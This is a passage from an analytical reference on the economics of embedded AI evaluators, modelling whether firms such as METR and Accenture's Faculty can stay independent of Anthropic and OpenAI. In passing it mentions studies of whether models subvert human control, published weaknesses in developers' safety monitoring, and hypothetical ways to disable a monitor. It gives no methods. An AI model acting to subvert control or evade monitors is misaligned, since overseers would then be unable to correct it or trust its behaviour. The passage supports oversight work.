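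Elicitation is the work most closely tied to one model. It means finding the conditions under which the model shows its full abilities. An AI agent works through a harness, the software that gives it tools and tracks its progress. OpenAI explains that the harness can change how well a model uses tools or recovers from mistakes, so an evaluator with a poor harness may underestimate what the model can do. Results for earlier models can still help. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on estimates of the length of software tasks that several Claude models can complete. But METR lists these estimates as public evidence, so a rival could use them too.

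| Setup work | How long it lasts | Advantage over an established rival |
|---|---|---|
| Test platform, general benchmarks, the evaluator's own security | All developers | None, because the rival has its own |
| Contract, vetting and access to internal systems | One developer | Yes |
| Knowledge of the developer's staff, monitoring and safety procedures | One developer | Yes, until the developer changes them |
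| Harness tuned to one model, analysis of one training run | One model | Little, because both start again with the next model |

An incumbent therefore has an advantage over an established rival only through developer-specific work that stays useful from one model to the next. General tools become outdated as models improve. According to METR's updated review, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for its models by early 2026, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Replacing such tests is hard, but every evaluator has to do it, incumbent or not.

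A rival that is new to the field must also pay for general tools. Suppose these cost 200 and the rival expects to spread the cost over four developers. It must then recover 50 from each, on top of what it spends learning about that developer. If every possible replacement were new to the field, the incumbent could charge as though the start-up cost were 50 higher. General tools can therefore add to an incumbent's rent while the field is small, but this should fade as more evaluators become established.

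### How much of the setup each new model repeats

The following extension of the pricing model is this reference's own, not a published result. Suppose that an incumbent evaluator must repeat a share d_K of the start-up work for each new model. This is the renewal share. Each engagement then costs the incumbent A + d_K K, while a newcomer's first engagement costs A + K. The incumbent's cost advantage is

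(A + K) − (A + d_K K) = (1 − d_K)K.

This amount replaces K in the basic model, and A + d_K K replaces A. The later fee and the value of incumbency become

F = A + d_K K + r[(1 − d_K)K + S]/(1 + r),

Q = (1 − d_K)K + S.

Here K excludes general tools, which an established rival already has, and r is the interest rate between one engagement and the next. The results below use A = 100, K = 40, S = 20 and r = 10 percent.

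| Renewal share (d_K) | Setup repeated for each model | First fee | Later fee | Value of incumbency (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 85.45 | 105.45 | 60 |
| 10% | 4 | 89.09 | 109.09 | 56 |
| 75% | 30 | 112.73 | 132.73 | 30 |
| 100% | 40 | 121.82 | 141.82 | 20 |

A high renewal share makes evaluation more expensive but leaves the evaluator with less to lose. At 75 percent, the developer pays 27 more per engagement than it would if nothing needed repeating, but Q is half as large. A high evaluation fee is therefore a poor sign that the evaluator depends on the developer.

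How often new models appear does not affect Q if the renewal share stays the same. If the developer hires an evaluator every six months instead of every year, the interest rate between engagements falls to about 4.9 percent. At a renewal share of 75 percent, the incumbent's margin on each engagement falls from 2.73 to 1.40, but it earns that margin twice as often.

Part of the developer's switching cost, S, may also recur, because engineers have to explain a new model to the evaluator whether or not it has worked with the developer before. If half of S recurs, only the other half favours the incumbent, and every value of Q in the table falls by 10.

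The comparison between 75 and 10 percent probably understates what happens when an evaluator becomes embedded, meaning it has continuing access inside the developer, close to that of an employee. An embedded evaluator still has to do the model-specific work, but it also has much more to learn about the developer. Suppose an ordinary outside tester's setup consists of 30 for the model and 10 for the developer. Embedding adds 80 of developer-specific work, so K rises from 40 to 120, the renewal share falls from 75 to 25 percent, and Q rises from 30 to 110.

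Evaluators have good reasons to want this kind of access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late to catch problems that arise while the developer is training it or using it internally. Many risks also depend on the developer's procedures and controls. For risks from misaligned models, METR considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessments of one model at its public release. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to examine the organisation as well as its models. These proposals would probably help evaluators discover more, but they would also make more of the setup work specific to the developer instead of to a single model, and so increase the rent.

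An evaluator's knowledge of a developer also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. They suggest periodic deep assessments for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and continuous automated monitoring for things that change quickly. An incumbent's lasting advantage should come mostly from knowing the things that change slowly. If a developer often rebuilt its internal systems, the renewal share could be high even for an embedded evaluator.

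### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. An evaluator that came close to that would be hard to replace quickly.

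Staff time gives a rough estimate of the start-up cost. If a replacement team needed three weeks to learn how the company works, that would take up about 6 percent of its first year. Three months would take up 25 percent, which is within the range of 20 to 40 percent of a yearly fee that seemed most plausible for the rent in financial auditing. One METR employee found weaknesses in some of Anthropic's monitoring systems in three weeks, but a team assessing the whole company would probably need longer.

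Three weeks after the announcement, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. That turnaround is weak evidence that a new evaluator could set up quickly, because METR had already worked on several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year. Confidentiality adds to the incumbent's advantage, because a successor could not catch up just by reading the study. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

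METR's advantage may not bring it much income. Its *Progress Report* thanks donors, and to the extent that they cover the cost of an evaluation, METR has no fee to lose if a developer dismisses it. It would still lose its access, and much of what it had learned would no longer be useful. For a donor-funded evaluator, the formula is a better measure of how hard the evaluator would be to replace than of how much money it has at stake.

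Accenture, a large consulting company, is a commercial evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 18, 2026), Anthropic announced that Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would lead an evaluation programme inside Anthropic. Faculty's staff will attack models to find weaknesses, test safeguards and assess alignment, which is roughly whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend $1 billion or more over five years on expanding capacity for this kind of evaluation.

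This averages at least $200 million a year for each company, but the spending is expected rather than certain, and it is for capacity in a whole field. It could cover hiring, computing power and general tests as well as work inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. Some of Anthropic's billion may therefore become Accenture's revenue and help pay for Accenture's own investment, so adding the two sums could count the same money twice.

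Accenture would lose less than $1 billion if Anthropic dismissed it, because it would avoid any spending still to come and could use general tools and trained staff elsewhere. Its lasting advantage depends on how much of the money goes into one-off setup, how much of that setup is specific to Anthropic, and how much of the specific part stays useful after a model is replaced. The three cases below are only illustrations, and they assume that a rival would have to spend as much as Accenture to reach the same position.

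| Use of Accenture's $1 billion | One-off setup | Specific to Anthropic | Outlasts a model | Lasting advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly general capacity | 50% | 10% | 50% | $25 million |
| Mixed | 50% | 25% | 80% | $100 million |
| Mostly setup inside Anthropic | 80% | 75% | 90% | $540 million |

Q would equal the figure in the last column plus Anthropic's switching cost. The largest figure in that column is more than 20 times the smallest, so the headline sum is a poor guide to how much Accenture has at stake. The lower two seem more plausible, because five years of spending would presumably include a lot of ordinary evaluation work, and some of what Accenture learned in the first year would be out of date by the fifth. But if no other developer hired Accenture as an evaluator, it would have no other customer for its general tools. It could then lose income it was counting on to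 recover their cost, like the manufacturer whose machine served only one customer.

Accenture and Anthropic also have a separate commercial relationship. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude and that tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would use its programming tool, Claude Code. The two companies also sell joint services to other businesses. The training covers how to use Claude, not how Anthropic monitors its models, so it probably saves Accenture little of the evaluator's start-up cost. But if a dispute over an evaluation put the joint business at risk, Accenture's profits from that business would add to Q, just as consulting profits do for a financial auditor. Anthropic would also risk losing business from Accenture, its largest Claude Code customer.

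### The pilots at OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months, or two person-years. Apollo will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Transluce, another outside evaluator, will spend six weeks on site reviewing the alignment tests OpenAI runs late in training, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

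The other two agreements are with METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's description of both. METR will first look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to have METR assess OpenAI's monitoring after that. Goodfire will help OpenAI's own researchers monitor and debug training, and Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

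The renewal share can differ between assessments for the same client, as it does in METR's two assessments for OpenAI. Records from a training run are mostly specific to that run, although methods for searching them carry over. A monitoring system is likely to outlast the model it watches, and METR has tested OpenAI's monitors once. If OpenAI replaced METR after the pilot, a successor could probably start on the next training run without much disadvantage, but it would have more to learn about the monitors.

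The short terms also limit the rent. The formula for Q assumes that the developer will keep hiring evaluators, but a pilot may end. If Apollo expected no further work from OpenAI, it would have no future income there to protect. If a second phase had a 50% chance of happening regardless of what Apollo reported, a Q of 110 would be worth 55. Anthropic describes a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presents its pilots as part of its commitments under that accord. But future work is much less certain under a pledge than under a law that requires annual audits.

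NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. An evaluator with narrower access learns less about the developer, so it probably gains less of an advantage. If OpenAI widened the access and made it permanent, its evaluators' position would become more like METR's at Anthropic.

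What an evaluator could earn elsewhere matters too. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If that figure is roughly right, one pilot must be worth only a tiny fraction of Goodfire's value. Losing a large developer's work might hurt Apollo and Transluce more, particularly if few other developers could replace it.

### Several evaluators, shared standards and reusable tools

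A rival that already works inside the developer has less to learn. In the embedded example, 90 of the start-up cost of 120 is developer-specific and the switching cost is 20, so Q is 110. Suppose another evaluator on site already has two-thirds of the developer-specific knowledge, and its existing contract and workspace reduce the switching cost to 5. Replacing the incumbent with this evaluator would cost another 30 in lasting setup, so Q falls to 35. With two evaluators on site, the developer pays for much of the setup twice but also gets two sets of findings.

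Anthropic and OpenAI each have several evaluators. Anthropic works with METR, Accenture and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But counting evaluators can overstate how easily one could replace another. OpenAI gave each of its four assessors a different focus, and had earlier used outside groups to test GPT-5 in areas as different as laboratory biology and hacking. Apollo and METR overlap most, since both are looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's training. Knowledge of biological risks would do little to help an evaluator take over an assessment of monitoring systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest that evaluators could form consortia when no single organisation has all the expertise needed. A consortium might also make replacement easier, because another member could take over from one that left.

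Standards can turn developer-specific work into general work. If every developer used the same contract and accepted the same security checks, an evaluator that had completed them for Anthropic would not need to repeat them for OpenAI. Anthropic says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Brundage and colleagues propose standardised terms of engagement and an accreditation programme. The saving may be modest, though. If contracts and vetting account for 15 of the 90 in the embedded example, removing them reduces Q only from 110 to 95. A demanding accreditation process could also keep out new evaluators, which might let the remaining ones insist on higher profits.

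Brundage and colleagues also propose cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, which could have the opposite effect. These periods protect independence, but they also prevent a new evaluator from catching up quickly by hiring the developer's former employees. Such a rule could still let an incumbent's team move to another evaluator and keep the developer as a client, as many Arthur Andersen teams did.

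Reusable tools mainly help new evaluators enter the field. METR has released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of tests, and at least one government unit uses it. Sharing such software reduces the cost of general tools, but a new evaluator still has to learn how Anthropic or OpenAI works. Brundage and colleagues want audit procedures to be automated and reproducible wherever feasible. If a departing incumbent had to hand over the automated tests it had written for a developer's own monitoring system, its successor would also avoid some developer-specific work.

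AI agents may make this technical work even cheaper. METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. A new evaluator could use them to connect its test platform to a developer's systems, or to read through internal code if the developer allowed it. But the agents did significantly worse at strategic judgement and at anticipating an adversary, which an evaluator needs to find the weak points in a developer's safeguards. What an incumbent has learned about these weak points may therefore stay valuable for longer than its software.

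## Whether AI developers can use that advantage to influence findings

A financial auditor that signs a false opinion risks being sued and losing its licence and some of its other clients. AI evaluators seem to risk much less. An auditor gains by compromising when its rent exceeds d(L + B)/(h − d), where h is the dismissal threat, d the chance of exposure, L the penalty and B the bond from other clients. If L and B are both zero and h is greater than d, any positive rent is enough. This condition is complicated to apply to evaluators because some of their losses would not be financial.

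### What a dismissed evaluator loses

A commercial evaluator that loses a client loses the fees minus the costs of doing the work. Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly, is one example. A nonprofit may charge no fee. METR relies on donations from foundations, individuals and pooled funds, with some support from the UK's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of the leading ones.

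These donations are large compared with the cost of one assessment. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative, arranged about $17 million for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work inside Anthropic from August to October took about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year. Even at $1 million per person-year, that work would cost less than 1 percent of the new commitments. METR could therefore keep paying its staff if any one developer stopped cooperating.

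Developers do give METR "significant free tokens", which it uses to run their models for evaluations, research and its own engineering. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are the main product these companies sell, and that METR's would be worth many millions of dollars if it resold them. If a developer withdrew the free tokens, METR would lose at most their list price for models that anyone can buy, because it could pay that price out of its donations. But METR cannot buy early access to unreleased models.

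The same is true of information. According to Bot Mutiny, METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff during those eleven weeks and studied internal data on training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR's Beth Barnes explains on the Effective Altruism Forum that developers' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models. METR therefore needs staff who understand current research, and it competes with the developers to hire them. An evaluator that lost its access might find it harder to maintain its expertise, attract good people and persuade governments to listen.

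Some donors presumably support METR because it has access that other researchers lack, and they might give less if it lost that access. Others might give more to an evaluator that a developer had dismissed for being honest. It isn't clear which reaction would be stronger, so donor support could either add to the rent or offset it.

### Where lost access differs from a lost fee

The developer can make much of what the evaluator has learned about it nearly useless by ending the engagement. Losing access resembles losing a quasi-rent in this important way.

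But access is valuable to an evaluator like METR mainly because it helps the evaluator tell the public the truth, and softening a finding destroys some of that value. Let V be what continued access is worth to the evaluator, and let g be the share of V that it destroys by compromising. With no penalty and no bond, compromise is worthwhile only if

(1 − d)(1 − g)V > (1 − h)V,

which simplifies to

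g < (h − d)/(1 − d).

With h at 0.5 and d at 0.05, the evaluator compromises only if doing so destroys less than about 47 percent of the access's value. This threshold does not depend on V, so more valuable access does not make compromise more attractive. For a firm that cares only about fees, g is zero, and any positive rent is enough to make compromise worthwhile, as before.

This is much more reassuring about outright falsehoods than about small concessions. An evaluator that exists to warn the public would gain little by hiding the main danger it was there to warn about. But suppose it can avoid a 50 percent chance of losing its access by dropping one harsh paragraph, which destroys 5 percent of the value of that access. Dropping the paragraph looks like the better choice even to someone who cares only about the mission. The evaluator may be right that it will do more good next year if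 it is still inside. But if it reasons this way every year, the public may never see the harsh criticism.

Refusing payment removes one source of pressure on an evaluator but leaves it without a harmless way to settle disputes. An honest auditor can sometimes keep an unhappy client by cutting its fee. An evaluator that works for free can offer only other concessions, such as a narrower scope, a later publication date or broader redaction rights, and these affect what the public learns.

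A nonprofit also has other uses for its staff. If skilled people are scarce, as Barnes suggests, a METR team that stopped working with Anthropic could start another project immediately. METR's loss would be the difference between what the team could achieve inside Anthropic and what it could achieve elsewhere. That difference may still be large, since few organisations develop models as capable as Anthropic's.

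### Penalties, exposure and other clients

US securities law lets investors sue an auditor over false accounts, but nothing comparable seems to exist for AI evaluation. Evaluators do not need a licence, so they have none to lose, and few people could prove that they lost money by relying on an evaluator's report. Fraud and negligence law still applies, and a contract could add penalties. But anyone suing an evaluator would struggle to show that it misjudged an uncertain risk carelessly or on purpose. L is therefore probably small.

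The threat of lawsuits may even discourage honest reports. In AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask for protection against retaliatory lawsuits by developers. If an honest report brought a 10 percent chance of legal costs worth 200, the expected cost would be 20. With h at 0.5 and d at 0.05, this would tempt the evaluator to misreport as much as an extra rent of about 44 would.

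A wrong finding is also hard to expose. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Suppose an evaluator reports a 1 percent chance of a serious accident in the next year when its evidence suggests 5 percent. If 5 percent is right, there is a 95 percent chance that no accident will happen and nobody will have reason to question the report. Even after an accident, the evaluator could say that an unlikely event had happened.

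Some findings are easier to check than others. If an evaluator reports a way to disable a monitoring system, the developer's engineers can try it. If the evaluator finds such a weakness but leaves it out, another tester may discover it later, but would struggle to prove that the evaluator had known about it. Overall judgements of risk, like the disputes over accounting estimates described earlier, combine a low d with a low L, so they are the findings a rent is most likely to influence.

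The bond from other clients is weak because there are so few of them. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which leaves at most four others if one is unhappy. Suppose access to each is worth the same, and exposure would cost METR all of them. With no legal penalty and h at 0.5, this deters compromise only if the chance of exposure is at least

0.5/(1 + 4) = 10 percent.

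If exposure made METR lose only a tenth of its access to the other four developers, the chance of exposure would have to be about 36 percent to deter leniency, compared with 5 percent for an auditor with 90 other clients under the same assumption. Other developers might not punish leniency at all, because an evaluator that went easy on a competitor might go easy on them.

METR's donors are probably a better bond than its short list of clients, because they pay for honesty and could withdraw their funding after a scandal. If exposure cost METR half of its $71 million in commitments and d were 5 percent, the threshold for its rent would be about $3.9 million. If it lost a tenth of those commitments, the threshold would be about $790,000. These figures treat access as if it had a price, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

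Finally, a developer can end or shrink an engagement quietly. A US public company must announce when it replaces its auditor, but no general rule requires AI developers to announce such changes. Evaluators may not be free to announce them either. METR (2026) assigns information about its relationships with developers to one of six confidentiality levels, from public to known by only a few of its staff. Anthropic has publicised its arrangement with METR so widely that a sudden end would probably attract attention, which makes a threat of dismissal less credible. Anthropic could more easily invite METR to fewer meetings or leave it out of the next assessment. METR's dated list of publications offers some protection, since readers might notice a gap.

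### A paid firm with other business

The embedded evaluator in the previous section had a rent of 110. Suppose it also has other business with the developer worth 90, and exposure would cost it 900 elsewhere. With h at 0.5 and d at 0.05, the threshold is 100. The rent from the evaluation alone is just above this, and the other business raises the total to 200, twice the threshold.

Accenture's position at Anthropic resembles this example, because the two companies sell joint services and Accenture is Anthropic's largest Claude Code customer. Accenture's size may protect its independence less than one would expect. An auditor's other clients need its opinions to be credible so that they can reassure lenders and investors. Most of Accenture's clients presumably hire it for consulting, and a company that wants a new payroll system has little reason to leave if Accenture is lenient with an AI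 developer. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the evaluation and may also depend on Anthropic much more than Accenture as a whole does, like the local audit offices discussed earlier.

Joint sales also create a problem that would remain even if Anthropic never threatened anyone. A report that Claude is unsafe could make Accenture's own customers less willing to buy services built on it. Let J be the profit Accenture would lose in this way. If h is zero, and exposure would not affect J, compromise pays when

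J > d(Q + L + B).

With only the evaluation's rent of 110 at risk, the right-hand side is about 50. An evaluator that expected to lose more than this in joint sales by reporting honestly would have a reason to soften the report on its own initiative. This is closer to an auditor owning shares in its client than to DeAngelo's problem, and protecting the evaluator from dismissal would not solve it.

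METR has no such sales to protect, and its donors would probably object to a false report. But it depends on access that the developer is free to refuse. Accenture could give up an engagement, lose some profit and carry on with its other work, whereas METR's purpose depends on seeing inside AI companies. Overall, METR seems better placed to resist pressure for a false conclusion, though it may be less able to resist pressure over terms. Even so, Anthropic says it gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than its other evaluators.

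### METR's criticism and Anthropic's redactions

METR has criticised Anthropic repeatedly without losing its access. In March 2026 it published some of the weaknesses its employee had found in Anthropic's monitoring. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from models automating AI research was low, and found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then wrote an updated review and expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly.

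The October review was harsher. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented, but kept all its conclusions.

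Two weeks later, METR disagreed with Anthropic about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one reason for the dispute. Anthropic's public report acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

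OpenAI's behaviour supports the same conclusion. In October, METR published several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, which a METR employee had found with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Less than a month later, OpenAI announced its pilot with METR. These events would be surprising if either developer dismissed evaluators for ordinary criticism, so h is probably low for findings of this kind.

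Publishing worse findings could still do METR serious harm. In both autumn reviews METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, that the risk was low, so the criticism may have done no more than embarrass Anthropic. A finding that obliged Anthropic to delay a valuable model would be a stronger test of METR's independence, and METR has not yet published one. Criticism can also help both sides, because it makes the evaluator's approval more believable the next time. Outsiders can't rule out that METR's staff left out criticism they had considered writing, but that is not evidence that they did.

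The strongest evidence of Anthropic's leverage is that it heavily redacted METR's November assessment of the same speed-up. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, and METR could still state its main conclusions freely. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

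These redactions do not show that METR changed a finding to protect its position. Anthropic's reason for them is plausible, and it would have had the same reason to redact the work of an evaluator with nothing to lose. An evaluator desperate to keep its access might have accepted the redactions without mentioning them. But the redactions do reduce d, the term in the threshold for the chance that an outsider could catch a wrong conclusion. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty.

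Deeper access may make this problem worse, because an evaluator that learns more from inside a company may be able to prove less of what it learns to outsiders. The October review, which drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report, needed no redactions. The November assessment drew on far more internal data and lost most of its best evidence to redactions. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has given up its veto under the new arrangement, but the company can still require redactions.

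To measure the effect of rents themselves, a researcher would need evaluators with different amounts at stake to assess the same thing, and some way to check their answers. The Gujarat trial used accurate pollution readings as the check. AI safety has no such check yet for most of the judgements that matter.

### The dispute over METR's independence

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges answers the title question with a flat no. The essay responds to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges objects that a bank supervisor works for the government and is backed by its power, while METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, so h in the threshold is close to zero. Gyges treats this objection as the least important, but it should probably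 come first if DeAngelo is right about where dependence comes from.

Gyges considers social ties the most serious problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from the work if it had to follow accountants' independence rules. Friendship creates a different kind of pressure from a rent, because criticising a friend is unpleasant even when there is no chance of being dismissed. The ties have an innocent explanation, which is that evaluators and developers hire from the same small group of experts. A rule that excluded everyone with such ties might therefore leave few people able to do the job.

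The objection about money covers donations as well as tokens. According to Gyges, METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research organisation, and that programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges adds that Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic. METR's ban on donations from employees of AI companies does not cover investors. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million, it is about 14 percent of the total, a loss METR would notice but could survive. A donor who invested in Anthropic might want lenient findings to protect the investment, but might equally want an early warning. Gyges offers no evidence that any funder has tried to influence METR's findings.

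Gyges's point about staffing is well supported, since METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. But a staff shortage mostly affects what METR can discover, and hiring more people would not by itself make METR more likely to report what it finds.

In its defence, METR says that accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority, and it promises to disclose any conflict of interest that it cannot remove. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) likewise sets out conflict-of-interest rules and argues that evaluators should learn from larger, more established industries. Such policies can deal with an employee's investments or friendships, but they cannot stop a developer from withdrawing access. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help criminals or competitors,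 so giving evaluators deep access is better than asking the public to take its word. This is a good reason to have METR rather than no outside evaluator, but it does not answer Gyges's point about authority.

flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down* suspects a bias in the opposite direction. In a brief on an OpenAI model, METR concluded that real validation "requires deep access to internal systems". The blog argues that describing an old problem as new and invisible from outside helps to justify a permanent role for the evaluator. An evaluator could indeed gain work by making risks sound worse. Financial auditors have little incentive of this kind, because the law requires companies to hire them whatever they find. But METR could be right about access and also benefit from it, and the argument gives no reason to think that its finding was false.

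### What each safeguard would change

The table compares the main proposals for the paid evaluator, which earns a rent of 110 from its evaluation and 90 from other business. If the evaluator is honest, it loses these rents with probability h. If it compromises, it is exposed with probability d and loses both rents plus 900 elsewhere. The table assumes that h is 0.5 and d is 0.05 unless a safeguard changes them. A protected term lowers h to 0.1 for the evaluation rent only. All the inputs are illustrative.

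| Safeguard | Expected loss from honesty | Expected loss from compromise | Does compromise pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 55 | Yes |
| A pool pays, but the developer still chooses | 100 | 55 | Yes |
| Ban on other business | 55 | 50.5 | Yes, slightly |
| Second evaluator already on site | 62.5 | 51.3 | Yes |
| Protected term | 56 | 55 | Yes, barely |
| Ban and second evaluator | 17.5 | 46.8 | No |
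| Ban and protected term | 11 | 50.5 | No |
| Chance of exposure doubles to 10% | 100 | 110 | No |

Anthropic acknowledges the problem with paying its own evaluator. Stanciuc reports that it plans to fund Accenture directly because no settled system exists, but thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources. In the table, a pool has no benefit if the developer still chooses the evaluator, as the Cohen Commission argued about auditors. A better pool would guarantee the evaluator's income even if one developer dismissed it, leaving the evaluator with only its access and its other business to lose. METR already has a similar arrangement through its donors, but Anthropic still decides what METR can see. Pooled funding would help commercial evaluators most, especially if the pool's manager also chose them. A government could also require developers to grant access, but the evaluator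 would then depend partly on the government.

A ban on other business removes the 90 and any potential loss of joint sales. The first of the AI Evaluator Forum's five conditions bans any significant other business and any payments that depend on the findings. The letter appeared on September 18, the day Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture. Accenture would have difficulty meeting the condition because of its joint business with Anthropic. However, the companies with enough staff to evaluate a large developer often do business with it already, so a strict ban might leave the work to small organisations like METR, which have too few people.

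The second condition asks developers to embed several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree. In the table, this only reduces the rent, because an evaluator already on site is easier to bring in as a replacement. That also makes the threat of dismissal more credible. If h rose to 0.9 for the evaluator with no other business, its expected loss from honesty would be 31.5, still below its expected loss from compromise. Several evaluators could also raise d, but only if they see the same evidence, because evaluators who each study a different risk can't catch one another's mistakes. For its March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR saw the full text and assessed Anthropic's redactions. A second evaluator could check METR's redacted evidence in the same way and publish only whether it agreed.

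The third condition calls for openness about methods, findings and the terms of access. Developers could redact only to protect certain interests, such as intellectual property and security, and only for a limited time. Anthropic's November redactions might well have protected such interests. The time limit would matter more, because evidence that could help a competitor today may be harmless in a year, and an evaluator that expects outsiders to read the evidence eventually has to be more careful now. In the example, doubling d is the only single change that makes honesty the better choice. The condition would also let evaluators speak directly to a developer's board. If the board decides whether the evaluator stays, this could weaken managers' influence over the evaluator, as audit committees were meant to do in financial auditing.

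The fourth condition, protection from retaliation, covers lawsuits and asks for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. It does not specifically guarantee continued access, which is what METR has most to lose. A fixed term could fill this gap, but it would have to specify the systems, people and data that the evaluator can see. Otherwise, the developer could honour the term and still shut the evaluator out. With a term this detailed, an evaluator with no other business would clearly do better by being honest. Renewal would remain a weak point. The protection would be much stronger if someone other than the developer decided on renewal, or if the developer at least had to explain publicly why an engagement had ended.

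The fifth condition, access equal to that of highly privileged employees, helps an evaluator discover problems but also gives it more to lose. In the previous section's example, embedding raised the rent from 30 to 110. Evaluators probably need this access anyway, because they are not useful if they cannot see the problems. But if the developer can withdraw access at will, deeper access makes the threat of withdrawal more effective, so protected terms become more important as access improves.
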